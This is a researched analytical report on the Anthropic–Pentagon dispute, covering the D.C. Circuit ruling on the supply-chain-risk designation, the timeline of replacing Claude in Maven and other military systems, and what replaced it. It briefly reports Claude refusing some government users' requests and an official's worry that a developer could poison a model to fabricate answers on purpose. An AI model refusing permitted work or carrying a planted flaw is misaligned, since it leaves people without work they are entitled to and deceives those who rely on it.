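On 25 September those two judges upheld the designation in No. 26-1049. Katsas wrote the opinion, and Henderson dissented. Katsas based his argument on the wording of the 2018 Act, which defines a supply chain risk as the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product, maliciously introduce an unwanted function, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" its design or operation so as to "deny", disrupt or otherwise manipulate its function. Anthropic argued that the whole list describes hostile acts, and that Congress had foreign spies and saboteurs in mind. Katsas disagreed. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), an analysis by a technology trade association that had supported Anthropic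 in court, reports that he took "manipulate" to mean skilfully arranging, operating or controlling something, and "deny" to mean declining to grant or allow it. With those meanings, a person can manipulate a product openly and for good reasons. Katsas wrote that the statutory definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", and he did not doubt the company's "noble intentions".

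Katsas then applied his definition to how Anthropic makes Claude. The company trains its models to refuse some tasks, such as helping to make biological weapons, and to follow a written "constitution" of principles. This meets the definition, which requires only that a company control its product's design so that the product declines to do certain things. The D.C. Circuit said such restrictions had stopped Claude more than once from doing what government users asked. Together with the dispute over the operation abroad, this gave the Pentagon "ample support" for finding a risk.

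Lin had considered one such refusal and gave it little weight. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which declined some of its requests, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. The military's version had different settings. Lin saw no sign of malice, but malice is irrelevant under Katsas's reading.

Anthropic's strongest factual point, that it has no "back door or remote 'kill switch'", did not help it in Washington either. Katsas accepted that the company cannot alter a model already in use, but said the Pentagon "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber". It will want the next version, which Anthropic will also have trained. This is a better argument than the one in Michael's memorandum because it does not depend on secret access, but the Pentagon can examine each new version and decline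 to install it. On less intrusive measures, Katsas held that Hegseth could make a "clean break" without examining every possible use of Claude by every contractor.

The majority dealt with Anthropic's other claims as follows.

- **Notice under the 2018 Act.** Hegseth had invoked urgency to skip the advance warning that the Act normally requires. Any mistake was harmless, the majority held, because the Pentagon sent its supporting material on 19 March, Anthropic responded, and Hegseth refused on 3 June to change his mind. An earlier hearing would have made no difference.
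- **Due process.** The need to act quickly allowed the Pentagon to hear Anthropic after the exclusion instead of before it.
- **Free speech.** The First Amendment protects Anthropic's advocacy on AI safety, but that advocacy did not cause the exclusion. The Pentagon acted because the company had refused a contract term that it considered essential.

The ruling on notice is the least convincing of these. Once an official has announced on social media that his decision "is final," a hearing in front of him is a weak substitute for one held before the decision. His later refusal to reconsider is also poor evidence that he would have rejected the same arguments in February.

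Henderson dissented on the meaning of the statute. She read "manipulate" alongside the neighbouring terms "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function", and concluded that Congress meant deliberate subversion by deceptive means. She did not think the word covered "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" that the government dislikes. She added that if whichever company replaced Anthropic ever objected to a demand from the secretary, it would have to give way or risk the same designation.

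Both readings have support in the text. Congress wrote "any person" in the 2018 Act where section 3252 has "an adversary", and Katsas gave that difference full effect. But a list that begins with sabotage is an odd place to put ordinary product design. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticised the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own statements pointed to a narrower purpose. The practical problem seems more serious. OpenAI and Google also train their models to refuse some requests, so on Katsas's definition they too manipulate their products, and only the secretary's judgement separates a trusted supplier from a national security risk.

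The two courts conflict on the Constitution but not on the statutes. The D.C. Circuit had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under section 3252, which has a narrower definition. On the constitutional question, both courts looked at the same officials and largely the same events, but Lin found that the motive was Anthropic's speech, while the D.C. Circuit found that the motive was the company's refusal to sign.

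### What the Pentagon and its contractors may do

The Pentagon may stop using Claude, as Lin said. Under the 2018 Act, it may also refuse to contract with Anthropic and bar its contractors from using Anthropic as a subcontractor on Pentagon work. It cannot exclude the company under section 3252 or enforce Hegseth's announcement that military contractors must cut all commercial ties with Anthropic. Hegseth's determination covers only the Pentagon's supply chain. Lin held that Trump's order to other federal agencies was unlawful retaliation, but no agency has to resume using Claude.

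Palantir therefore cannot keep Claude in Maven, or in other software it runs for the Pentagon, without the Pentagon's permission. It can still offer Claude to insurers, hospitals and other commercial customers. Under Hegseth's original announcement, it would have had to choose between working with Anthropic and working with the US military. The ruling in Washington came 16 days before Sankar's interview, so by then Palantir had no legal say in whether the removal went ahead.

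Some cases remain unclear. A Palantir programmer who uses Claude to write code for Maven does not put the model into a military system, but a cautious lawyer might still say that Anthropic is helping to perform the contract. This uncertainty can lead companies to drop Anthropic's products even where the ban does not legally apply. Lawyers at Blank Rome advised contractors to consider whether to eliminate the products entirely, according to Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*. A company that does so will do voluntarily much of what Lin said Hegseth could not order.

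### The industry's reaction and the request for a rehearing

Outside parties filed fifteen briefs supporting Anthropic in the Washington case and one supporting the Pentagon, which came from a fellow at the America First Policy Institute. Anthropic's supporters included 149 former judges, former service secretaries and retired senior officers, Catholic theologians, and employees of OpenAI and Google writing in a personal capacity. Some of those employees worked for companies that stood to take over Anthropic's work. Four technology trade associations also filed a brief.

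One of the four was the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA). AM 590 The Answer's *Appeals court rebuffs Anthropic in latest round of its AI battle* reported that its chief executive, Matt Schruers, had complained in April of "substantial business uncertainty". After the September ruling, CCIA argued that the majority had turned a protection against foreign espionage into a way of coercing suppliers. The worry is reasonable, although trade associations tend to dislike anything that gives a buyer more power over their members. Law360's *DC Circ. Anthropic Ruling Could Chill Contractor Speech* predicted that contractors might become more careful about airing disputes with the Pentagon. If so, the public will hear less about the terms on which the military uses AI, most of which became known in this case only because of the dispute.

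On 13 October, two days after Sankar's interview, Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, either before the same three judges or before the full court ("en banc"). According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), Anthropic argued that the majority had given the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, had wrongly excused the missing notice, and had ignored Hegseth's own words about the company's "ideology". It also complained that it had received "less procedural protection than purported foreign terrorist organizations". The Pentagon declined to comment. Law360's *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic* reports that Leon Panetta, a former defense secretary and CIA director, was among those who urged the full court to take the case.

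Full-court rehearings are rare, but Anthropic has better prospects than most applicants because it has a dissent in its favor and a conflicting ruling from another court. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, counted three major cases since 2018 in which the D.C. Circuit had reversed rulings that sided with the executive, and thought a rehearing likely. The court had not yet decided whether to grant one when he wrote on 20 November. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse also listed the case as ongoing that month, so it had not been settled. If the D.C. Circuit denies a rehearing, Anthropic can still go to the Supreme Court. The exclusion remains in force in the meantime unless a court suspends it.

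## When the Pentagon stopped using Claude

Sankar told CBS that Claude had "already been replaced" seven months after the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered its removal. The public evidence supports him on Maven, and probably on the Pentagon's other classified systems. But the Pentagon finished about five weeks after its original deadline, and accounts of when Maven switched differ by months. It is unclear whether the claim holds for the National Security Agency (NSA), which is part of the Pentagon and was reportedly using an Anthropic model in the spring.

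The date is hard to establish partly because "replaced" is ambiguous. Changing the language model on a classified network takes several steps, and someone could honestly use the word after any of them. Engineers install the new model on accredited machines and connect it to the software that people use. Administrators then make it the default for new questions. Next, staff have to test each tool built around Claude, and perhaps rewrite part of it, because instructions written for one model can give worse results with another. Administrators can safely switch off access to Claude and delete the copy only after this work is done. In a large organisation, the deletion can come months after the new model becomes the default.

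### The slow start

When the phase-out began, US forces were using Claude in the war with Iran, as Ticong (2026) reported on 5 March in *Pentagon Used Anthropic's Claude in Iran War Despite Federal Ban*, citing CBS News. The word "despite" in that title is a little unfair, because the ban allowed the Pentagon six months for the phase-out.

On 17 March Cameron Stanley, the head of CDAO, estimated that the Pentagon would need over a month before it could start moving off the Anthropic products used in the Iran operations, according to Bloomberg's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026). That would put the start in the second half of April at the earliest. He sounds more hopeful in heise online's *Pentagon begins replacing Anthropic, OpenAI AI services ready*, which reports him saying that work on several other models had begun and that he expected them to be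 ready very soon. Both statements can be true, because installing a model is quicker than moving a headquarters onto it during a war, and a commander has little reason to welcome an unfamiliar tool in the middle of a campaign if the old one works.

Colonel Arlon Smith, who directs a Marine programme called Project Dynamis, said on 20 March that the Marine Corps would not be using Claude in Maven, citing the department's recent guidance. Rozouvan and Barton reported his remarks for the defence-intelligence company Janes in *US Marine Corps will not be using Claude AI LLMs*. They don't say whether the Corps had been using Claude there, so it may simply have decided not to start. Either way, the Corps had ruled out Claude weeks before the Pentagon began removing it from operations against Iran, so a single date for the whole Pentagon would obscure such differences.

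By 8 June the Pentagon was testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI as replacements across its classified systems, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026). More than half of the six months had passed. The Pentagon may already have switched some systems by then while still testing candidates for others.

The Air Force Research Laboratory, which develops technology for the Air Force, told its contractors to find and remove all Anthropic products and services by 1 September. TechNews' *封殺速度加快，美空軍內部下令全面移除 Anthropic 期限比五角大廈還早* (2026), which relies on a memo obtained by the trade publication Breaking Defense, presents this as earlier than the Pentagon's own deadline, but the 180 days in the chief information officer's order of 5 March also ended on 1 September. The Pentagon may have already given itself more time by July, or the period for contractors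 may have started later than the one for its own offices.

### A deadline missed by about five weeks

The BBC reported on 5 October that the Pentagon had stopped using Claude and Anthropic's other products, according to *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (정, 2026), an article on the Korean news site iNews24. The Pentagon had originally planned to remove them all by the end of August. The table counts the days from each known deadline to the BBC's report, though the Pentagon may have stopped using them slightly earlier.

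| Deadline | Date | Days before 5 October |
|---|---|---|
| Six months from Trump's and Hegseth's announcements of 27 February | 27 August | 39 |
| The Pentagon's original target, according to 정 | End of August | 35 |
| 180 days from the chief information officer's order of 5 March | 1 September | 34 |
| Michael's forecast of 10 September | End of September | 5 |

Michael's end-of-September date was therefore a revised one. The Pentagon came close to meeting it but missed the deadline it had set itself in the spring. *El Pentágono deja de usar Claude de Anthropic* (2026), from the Spanish news site Qué!, puts the withdrawal more than a month after Hegseth's deadline, which agrees with the table. 정's figure of about two months does not match the table. 정 also places the stop eight months after the February designation, when the actual gap was a little over seven, so 정 was probably counting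 calendar months from August to October.

정 attributes the delay to the number of systems that contained Claude. Two weeks later, Qué! complained in a headline that nobody had explained the delay. 정's explanation is plausible, since Michael had already said how much work it took to put a new model on a classified network. If it is right, the Pentagon either did not know in March how widely Claude was used or underestimated the work of removing it.

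The delay also weakens one of the Pentagon's legal arguments. Hegseth claimed urgency in order to skip the advance notice that the 2018 Act normally requires, but the Pentagon then kept using Claude for seven months. An official could believe both that Claude was dangerous in the long run and that removing it overnight from a headquarters at war would be worse. That supports a gradual phase-out, but it is a poor reason for skipping the notice, because the Pentagon expected to rely on Anthropic until the end of August and could have given it a few days in March to reply.

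### When Maven changed over

On 10 September, Michael told reporters that "about 90%" of the work had moved to other models and that the Pentagon was on track to finish by the end of the month. He said all of the Maven and Palantir work had moved "months ago". Vincent's September article treats these figures as covering the military's classified systems, but in the remarks it quotes, Michael does not say what he was counting. The 90% could refer to systems, users or requests, and these could represent very different amounts of work because a few systems may account for most of the use.

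Sources quoted in the press in early October said that Claude had still been in Maven the week before, around the end of September. If Michael's "months" meant at least two, Maven had finished switching from Claude by about 10 July, nearly three months before those sources said it was still there.

Michael's version is possible but leaves little time for the switch. Stanley did not expect the transition in the Iran operations to start before the second half of April, and the Pentagon was still testing replacements on 8 June. Maven would have had to switch from Claude between late April and early July, either ahead of the systems that were still in testing or in the few weeks after the tests. The Pentagon had good reason to start with Maven, because one company ran the software and could make the change for everyone, but also to leave it until late, because commanders were using it to fight.

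The unfinished tenth does not resolve the conflict, because if all the Palantir work had moved by 10 September, the remaining work was outside Palantir's software. Anyone who reported seeing Claude in Maven at the end of the month was contradicting Michael about the part he had described as complete.

Both accounts could be partly true, because new work may have moved to other models first. Maven lets staff build their own functions around a language model, and Sankar told CBS that the people who build applications choose which models to use. If Palantir made another model the default in June, for example, an officer starting something new would have gotten that model, while an assistant that a colleague built in 2025 would have kept sending requests to Claude until somebody changed it. Michael might have called the transition complete at that point, even though the older assistant still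 used Claude.

Some commands may have moved later than others. Every combatant command uses Maven, and Central Command, which was running the war with Iran, had the strongest reason to wait. If any did move later, Michael was wrong when he said "all." He may have been repeating a report from subordinates that described most commands and left out the late ones.

It is also possible that the Pentagon left Claude available after most users had stopped relying on it. Administrators often keep an old system for a while in case the new one fails, and a copy of Claude on a classified network would keep working until someone removed it. A source who said that Claude was still in Maven may have meant only that users could still select it. Michael told reporters how Maven's users compared ChatGPT and Grok with Claude, and that comparison is easiest to make when all three are available.

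Michael may instead have exaggerated. He had been fighting Anthropic since December, and the D.C. Circuit was about to rule on whether the Pentagon could shut the company out. Reports of a quick, easy exit helped his side. But he also volunteered that a tenth of the work was unfinished, which he didn't need to do if he only wanted to impress. The sources whose accounts differed from his may have known their own headquarters well but little about the rest of Maven.

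The evidence favours a staggered changeover, in which new models arrived in Maven over the summer and Claude remained in some commands or older tools until late September. The Marine Corps had already ruled Claude out in March, when Central Command could not, so the forces were not switching at the same pace. 정's explanation for the missed deadline, that Claude was in too many systems, also suggests a staggered changeover. Unused access would not explain the delay, because switching it off takes little time. On this reading, Michael's claim was true of most of Maven, but not "all" of it.

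Sankar's literal claim fits either account, because he gave no date for the change in the published quotations. Even the sources who contradict Michael place Claude in Maven no later than the week before the Pentagon's announcement, and Sankar spoke six days after the BBC reported that announcement. The date matters much more for his other claim, that operations did not suffer. If Maven had moved by early July, US forces had worked with the new models for three months when he said so, but they had used them for less than two weeks in any part of Maven that moved at the end of September.

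### What "the Pentagon" covers

Brennan had asked Sankar about Anthropic's models at the Pentagon, and his answer covered the whole department. He was best placed to know about Maven. The evidence for the rest of the department varies widely.

The Pentagon had also used Claude on classified work outside Palantir's software, for example in the imagery pilot. The public evidence on these systems consists of Michael's estimate of 90 percent, his forecast for the rest, and the Pentagon's statement in early October that use had stopped. The statement came five days after his forecast date, so the two are at least consistent. But Michael did not name the systems in the remaining 10 percent, and outsiders cannot check them individually.

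Claude was never added to GenAI.mil, so it did not have to be replaced there. When the Pentagon launched the platform in December 2025, only Google's Gemini was available, and officials said that Claude, ChatGPT and Grok would follow. Vincent (2026) reports in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* that the dispute with Anthropic stopped the plan to add Claude. ChatGPT and Grok appeared on the platform on 31 August, the day before the chief information officer's 180 days ran out, so it is easy to mistake them for Claude's replacements. But they were cleared only for Impact Level 5, which covers sensitive but unclassified data, whereas Claude had run at Impact Level 6, for secret data. Their arrival on GenAI.mil is therefore no evidence either way about Maven.

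Some Pentagon staff probably still use Claude privately. One US official with access to GenAI.mil told Vincent in September that they paid for Claude and used it on a home computer, which the order to remove Anthropic's products from the department's systems does not cover.

#### Contractors

Defence companies began dropping Claude within days of the ban. Alexander Harstrick, managing partner of the investment firm J2 Ventures, told CNBC that ten of its portfolio companies that work with the Pentagon had backed off using Claude for defence work and were looking for a replacement. Capital Brief's *Defence tech companies drop Claude after Pentagon blacklists Anthropic* quotes him as saying the companies were "very strict" in interpreting the requirements. These start-ups had large defence contracts, and their dependence on one customer gave them good reason to be strict. A large firm with mostly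 civilian business might well have waited for the courts.

The Air Force Research Laboratory's memo is better evidence of what the Pentagon demanded, because it came from a customer and set a date. It does not show how many contractors complied or whether the laboratory checked. The boundaries did not become clearer as the deadline passed. On 3 September Michael posted that Anthropic was "still a designated supply chain risk" in the department and in the defence industrial base, meaning the companies that supply it. Judge Lin had struck down Hegseth's order to those companies a week earlier. In FedScoop's *Anthropic faces different government responses as Pentagon battle continues* (2026), Simona Grossi, a law professor who had filed a brief supporting Anthropic, said that the government would have to explain how it could apply the remaining designation without breaching the judge's injunction.

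The D.C. Circuit settled part of this three weeks later when it upheld the designation under the 2018 Act. Still, a contractor's private use of Claude, such as drafting emails or writing code for a civilian customer, is not use by the Pentagon, so Sankar's claim does not have to cover it.

#### The NSA and other agencies

The NSA, which intercepts foreign communications and protects government networks, is the hardest case. It is part of the Department of Defense, so a claim about "the Pentagon" formally includes it. In April, about seven weeks after Hegseth declared Anthropic a risk, press reports said the NSA was using the company's Mythos model. Jessica Tillipman, who teaches government procurement law at George Washington University, told FedScoop that officials' messaging about Anthropic seemed contradictory "because it is".

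On 23 June, DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access amid Anthropic supply chain dispute* that parts of the NSA could no longer use Mythos, which suggests that others still could. It is unclear whether the agency had regained the lost access by October, or whether anyone there was still using the model then.

If the Pentagon's early October statement covered every component, it included the NSA, and any use of Claude there should have ended. But the press office may not have been thinking of an intelligence agency with its own networks and reasons for secrecy when it announced the end of Claude in military systems, and Sankar probably was not either. His claim is weakest here because a single office with continued access would make it false for the department as a whole. It would still be true of the systems that US commanders use to plan operations.

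Trump's order of 27 February told every agency to stop using Claude, but the government followed it unevenly. According to FedScoop, the Federal Communications Commission placed orders for Claude in May and July, and the Energy Department's chief information officer said that "everybody wants" it there. This does not contradict Sankar, who made no claim about civilian agencies.

### Since October

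Before Sankar spoke, the administration had sent mixed signals about reconciling with Anthropic. On 2 September Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, told Bloomberg that Anthropic and the government were "in tune together". Michael posted about the designation the next day. His post was the better guide to what would happen on military networks, because the Pentagon, not the Commerce Department, decides what runs on them.

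Ten days after the CBS interview, the Pentagon and Anthropic were still at an impasse over the limits on military use, according to *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision* (Vincent, 2026). Seventeen former national security officials, including Susan Rice and Jake Sullivan, had just asked the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. They argued that the September ruling applies nationwide because Congress gave that court sole authority over these designations, and that no other court could revisit it. On that view, Anthropic could not return to the Pentagon by winning in another court.

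The request for a rehearing was still pending on 20 November, so the litigation had not reopened the Pentagon to Claude by then. Exceptions are harder to trace because the Pentagon could let one office keep or regain an Anthropic model without announcing it. The public learned of the NSA's use of Mythos only through the press. The record for November and early December is too sparse to rule out such a waiver.

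## What replaced Claude, and the effect on operations

Sankar also told CBS that the switch had not affected operations. He may have meant only that losing Claude did not stop or delay any operation, which is easy to believe because Maven was helping to find targets in combat before it had Claude, and the Pentagon took seven months to make the switch. But most viewers would have taken him to mean that staff now do the same work as quickly and accurately as before. The only public evidence for that is a few remarks by officials.

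### The new models and their agreements

Sankar listed models from xAI, OpenAI and Google, as well as open-weight models such as Nvidia's Nemotron, according to Stan. The agreements for classified networks that the Pentagon announced on 1 May 2026 cover all four companies. The Department of War's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* lists SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. SpaceX now includes xAI, according to the Office of Senator Warren's *Letter to DoD re AI contracts* (2026).

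The agreements allow "lawful operational use" (press release quoted in DefenseScoop, 2026), which is close to the term Anthropic had refused. They apply to Impact Level 6, for secret data, and Impact Level 7, for more tightly restricted data, according to Federal News Network's *DoD strikes deals with major tech firms to deploy AI on classified networks* (2026).

| Model | On GenAI.mil (unclassified) | Agreements for classified networks | Public evidence of classified use |
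|---|---|---|---|
| Grok (xAI) | Agreement 22 December 2025; available 31 August 2026 | Approval by March 2026; 1 May agreement through SpaceX | Michael: Maven users find it fast |
| ChatGPT (OpenAI) | Agreement 9 February 2026; available 31 August 2026 | Deal at the time of the ban; 1 May agreement | Michael: Maven users like it |
| Gemini (Google) | Available 9 December 2025 | 1 May agreement | In testing in June |
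| Nemotron (Nvidia) | None announced | 1 May agreement with Nvidia | Sankar's remark |

Grok reached GenAI.mil after the early 2026 target for initial deployment given in the Department of War's *The War Department to Expand AI Arsenal on GenAI.mil With xAI*. According to Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*, OpenAI announced its classified deal within hours of Anthropic's blacklisting. As of March, the Pentagon had approved OpenAI and xAI for classified work, while Google was starting on unclassified networks, according to Digital Watch's *Anthropic dispute pushes Pentagon toward new AI providers*.

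The May announcement did not give prices, model versions or availability dates. Two months later the Office of Senator Warren complained that the Pentagon was not telling Congress or the public how it used the tools. Working out which systems use which models therefore means relying on officials' passing comments. Those comments are adequate evidence that Maven uses ChatGPT and Grok. Sankar is the only source for the use of Nemotron, and he did not say which systems use it.

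If Michael was right that Maven switched "months" before September, ChatGPT or Grok was probably handling secret data in Maven before either was available for unclassified work on GenAI.mil. Maven may have come first because it has far fewer users and Palantir already had an approved place to run a language model for them. GenAI.mil is open to more than 3 million people, and 1.7 million of them had used it by the end of August, according to the Department of War.

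OpenAI has said that ChatGPT is a poor fit for combat because it needs a connection and a lot of computing power, according to Nextgov's *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (2026). Michael's praise for ChatGPT in Maven does not necessarily contradict this, since a headquarters can have both. A small open-weight model on a local machine would better suit a field unit that has neither. That could be why Nemotron is on Sankar's list, though the Pentagon has not said so.

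### What changing a model involves

"It's simple to swap out the models and to install new ones," a source close to Palantir told Scientific American in March. This is true of the part that Palantir's platform handles. Maven's tools reach the language model through the platform, which can convert requests if a new model requires a different format. User permissions and activity logs can stay the same. An administrator can also run two models side by side, or go back to the old one if the new one performs poorly.

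The platform helps much less with first getting a model onto a secure network. A former defence official told Nextgov that preparing a frontier model for GenAI.mil is "arduous". Staff have to find computers to run it, keep track of users and their security conditions, compile the data it will draw on and anticipate what people will ask. The Defense Information Systems Agency, which runs the Pentagon's networks, builds the environment, while the NSA looks for ways an attacker could get in or the model could get out. Work on ChatGPT for GenAI.mil began in February. In June, an OpenAI official expected it to be ready in early July, but it took until the end of August.

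Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official now at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, called software changes at the Pentagon "excruciating". She said even installing Microsoft Office "takes months and months and months".

Security approval also doesn't guarantee that a model will, for example, write good summaries. eWeek's *Pentagon Adds ChatGPT Mil and Grok to Its Secure AI Platform* points out that approval concerns the environment and the information a tool may handle, not its accuracy on a given task.

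Someone also has to adapt the instructions, or prompts, inside each tool. When the Pentagon began comparing possible replacements in March, it found that models responded differently to the same prompts and that rewording them for each model improved the results. The Star's *Pentagon tests rival AI models in race to replace Anthropic* (2026), a Bloomberg story, attributes this to a senior defence official. A platform can store a separate prompt for each model, but someone who knows the task has to find the wording that works.

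That person may have less help than before. *Top Pentagon official recalls the ‘whoa moment’* (Ma, 2026) quotes Michael as saying that Anthropic had become "deeply embedded" in the department, and reports him saying that its rivals had been slower to provide engineers who work alongside the customer. Some of what Anthropic's engineers knew about making Claude useful would not carry over to ChatGPT.

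Finally, the staff have to learn the new model's faults. People who have used Claude for months know which questions it handles badly and which answers need checking. Kahn, who studies automation bias (the tendency to trust a machine too much), worried that during the transition people would keep checking for Claude's mistakes while the new model made different ones. She called this a "slightly heightened risk" in the early stages.

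### An example: summarising intelligence reports

Suppose an analyst built a tool in 2025 that reads each night's reports about a foreign port and writes half a page for the morning briefing. The prompt tells the model to make at most five points, give the report number after each one, and keep any doubts the reports express. Another part of the tool turns the report numbers into links so an officer can open the original reports.

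An administrator now selects a different model. The tool runs immediately, and the summary reads well. But the new model puts all the report numbers at the end, which breaks the links. The analyst notices on the first morning and fixes the prompt in ten minutes.

Other faults are harder to see. The summary could leave out the word "possibly" from a report that a ship was "possibly" carrying missiles. If 40 reports come in on a busy night, more than the new model can take at once, the tool could drop the last few without warning. The model might also refuse to summarise a report that explains how to make a bomb. Refusals may be less of a problem, because OpenAI, Google and xAI had lifted their ordinary safeguards for unclassified military systems by February, according to Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* (2026).

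To find such faults, the analyst could take the reports from 200 past nights, have colleagues agree on what each night's summary should have contained, and run both models on the reports. Suppose each model makes a serious mistake on 10 of the nights. The staff have had a year to learn where Claude goes wrong, so they catch 8 of its 10 mistakes before the briefing. They catch only 4 of the new model's, because they are still checking where Claude tended to go wrong. The commander now hears 6 wrong summaries instead of 2, although the two models are equally accurate.

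These numbers are invented, and the gap would shrink as people learned, but they illustrate why testing the models alone would not settle Sankar's claim. The claim depends on how many mistakes get past the staff. That number is likely to be highest just after a switch, which for some commands may have been as late as the end of September.

Kahn described the Pentagon's Claude as more like a chatbot that sat "on top" of existing software, with no connection to weapons. A person had to act on what it wrote, so a wrong summary would not by itself fire a weapon. But if a report says a ship was "possibly" carrying missiles and the summary leaves out "possibly", an officer who reads the summary has a worse basis for a decision than one who reads the report.

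### What users have said

The most direct account comes from Michael, who told reporters on 10 September that the move away from Anthropic had "been great". He said Maven users who had seen newer versions of ChatGPT "liked it a lot better than Anthropic" and had found Grok "way faster than both of them". Vincent quotes no figures from him, and Michael did not say how many users he meant or how anyone had collected their views.

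Even if he reported them accurately, the comparison may not have been fair. After the ban, the Pentagon had little reason to install new versions of Claude on its classified networks, so users were probably comparing a recent ChatGPT with a Claude from early in the year or before. A preference for the newer product would be weak evidence about how the two companies compare. Also, an answer that arrives in five seconds instead of twenty saves an analyst time only if it doesn't take longer to check.

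The Pentagon ran a more systematic trial with 25 "power users", people who already used the department's AI tools heavily, across five regional commands. They tried models from OpenAI, Google and others on a platform separate from Maven. The senior official told Bloomberg that some had expected to prefer Claude, but that there had been less resistance to the other models than the Pentagon had feared.

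This deserves some weight, because people who have built their own ways of working around a model have the most to lose when it is replaced. They are also better than most at rewording a prompt until it works, so their experience may make the new models look better than they are. An officer who uses the tool twice a week and types the same question each time could have more trouble. The trial also took place outside Maven, so it did not show whether the tools people had built there would still work.

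#### Twenty minutes or four hours

One remark appears to be strong evidence to the contrary. An unnamed US official told Vincent that with Claude at home they could do in 20 minutes what took four hours on government systems. The official said this within two weeks of ChatGPT and Grok joining Gemini on GenAI.mil.

The official's own explanation was mostly about missing features. GenAI.mil offered no API, which lets other programs send requests to a model, so users had to copy text into a chat window and copy the answer out again. The official could not build agents or use the model inside their email inbox. At home, an agent could read 30 routine emails and draft the replies, but on GenAI.mil the official would have to paste in each message separately. Putting Claude on GenAI.mil would not have removed that work, and ChatGPT at home might have saved nearly as much time as Claude did.

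The complaint about agents is puzzling. The Pentagon said in May that GenAI.mil users had already deployed "hundreds of thousands of agents", and in July it was training sailors in Hawaii to build them. The official may have lacked access, or may have meant something more capable than the agents users build on GenAI.mil.

The official was also not comparing work before and after Claude was replaced, since Claude was never on GenAI.mil and the official was not describing Maven. The remark is good evidence that government computers are frustrating to work on, but poor evidence about whether replacing Claude hurt operations.

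Other users were more positive, in general terms. One official in Vincent's article won't see staff who bring work they haven't run through AI at least once. An official quoted by Nextgov likes Gemini for searching and ChatGPT for working with text. Both were giving opinions about office work, and neither compared the new models with Claude.

### What a proper test would need

To show that the change had no effect, the Pentagon would have to compare the same kinds of work before and after it. For the summarising tool, it would have to count omitted facts, invented facts and dropped caveats, both in the model's draft and in the version that reached the commander, and time the whole task, including the checking. For target work, it could count the nominations that reviewers sent back because of a wrong location or an out-of-date record. These caught errors are a better measure than mistaken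 strikes, which are too rare to show a trend over a few months.

If Claude made a serious mistake in 1 percent of summaries and its replacement in 2 percent, a small trial would probably miss the difference. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting it at the usual standard of statistical significance, the Pentagon would need about 2,300 summaries from each model, so each of the 25 power users would have to check more than 90 per model. Asking users which model they like is much quicker, but it would not reveal a difference of this size.

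A simple before-and-after comparison could still mislead, because the intensity of the war with Iran changed and Palantir may have changed other parts of Maven in the same months. Commands probably stopped using Claude at different times. If so, the Pentagon could compare those that had switched with those that had not. It can no longer do this with new work, but the logs may still contain the data it needs.

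In May, the senior official declined to share the trial's measurements or interim rankings but said the Pentagon might publish the final evaluation. There is no sign that it has done so, or that Palantir has published any figures. Sankar may have seen internal results that support him. Without those results, outsiders can say only that no failure caused by the switch has become public, and such failures would probably be secret.

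### One supplier or several

Michael wanted more than one model even before the ban. He said on a podcast in March that when he heard Anthropic had asked about the Maduro raid, he wondered what would happen if "some refusal happened for the next fight like this one". He raised the concern with Hegseth, and the Pentagon's leaders had what Michael called a "whoa moment" when they realised that they depended on one company and had no alternative. Ma reported that Michael concluded he needed "redundancy" and wanted every company's model on identical terms.

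Michael feared losing Claude suddenly, in the middle of an operation. The Pentagon instead kept using it for seven months while it prepared the alternatives, so a smooth replacement would not prove his fear wrong.

He is right about the principle, because a headquarters with a second model can carry on if one supplier goes bankrupt, falls behind or objects to a mission. Having several suppliers also weakens each one's bargaining position. This may matter with OpenAI, which accepted the Pentagon's terms and then hurriedly added limits on surveillance after a backlash, according to Scientific American. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has argued that the agreement preserves both of Anthropic's red lines, according to eWeek's *Pentagon Seeks Anthropic Alternatives Amid $200M Contract Dispute*. If so, the Pentagon still depends partly on a company that sets conditions, but it can now turn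 to others.

Redundancy is a reason to add suppliers, but the Pentagon also removed one. A department that wanted as many good models as possible would have kept Claude for the uses Anthropic allowed, which included nearly everything the military was doing with it. Michael answered that rivals would match Anthropic's best models every month or two. That reduces the loss but does not make the Pentagon safer without Claude than with it.

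Michael also worried that a rogue developer could "poison the model", for example by training it to make things up on purpose. Having more suppliers reduces this risk only if someone compares their models' answers. The Air Force Personnel Center's *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options* suggests that users can now get "a first, second and third opinion". But three opinions take longer to read than one, and models that learned from much the same text can share a mistake. Each new supplier also adds employees who could poison a model.

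Testing is probably the largest burden. If a command wants each of its 50 tools to work with four models, it has 200 combinations to check. If each company releases a new version every two months, that becomes 1,200 checks a year, plus a security review for every release. The command could avoid most of this work by giving each tool one model and updating it once a year, but its models would then be up to a year old, and it would have no tested replacement if a supplier dropped out.

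## How AI speeds the planning of strikes

Sankar told CBS that planning 1,000 strikes for a single day would once have taken 50 people two weeks, and that one person can now do it in four hours with AI. "People jump immediately to something like AI picking the targets," he said, according to Stan. "That's not what's happening." He described targeting as a process that AI speeds up without choosing the targets.

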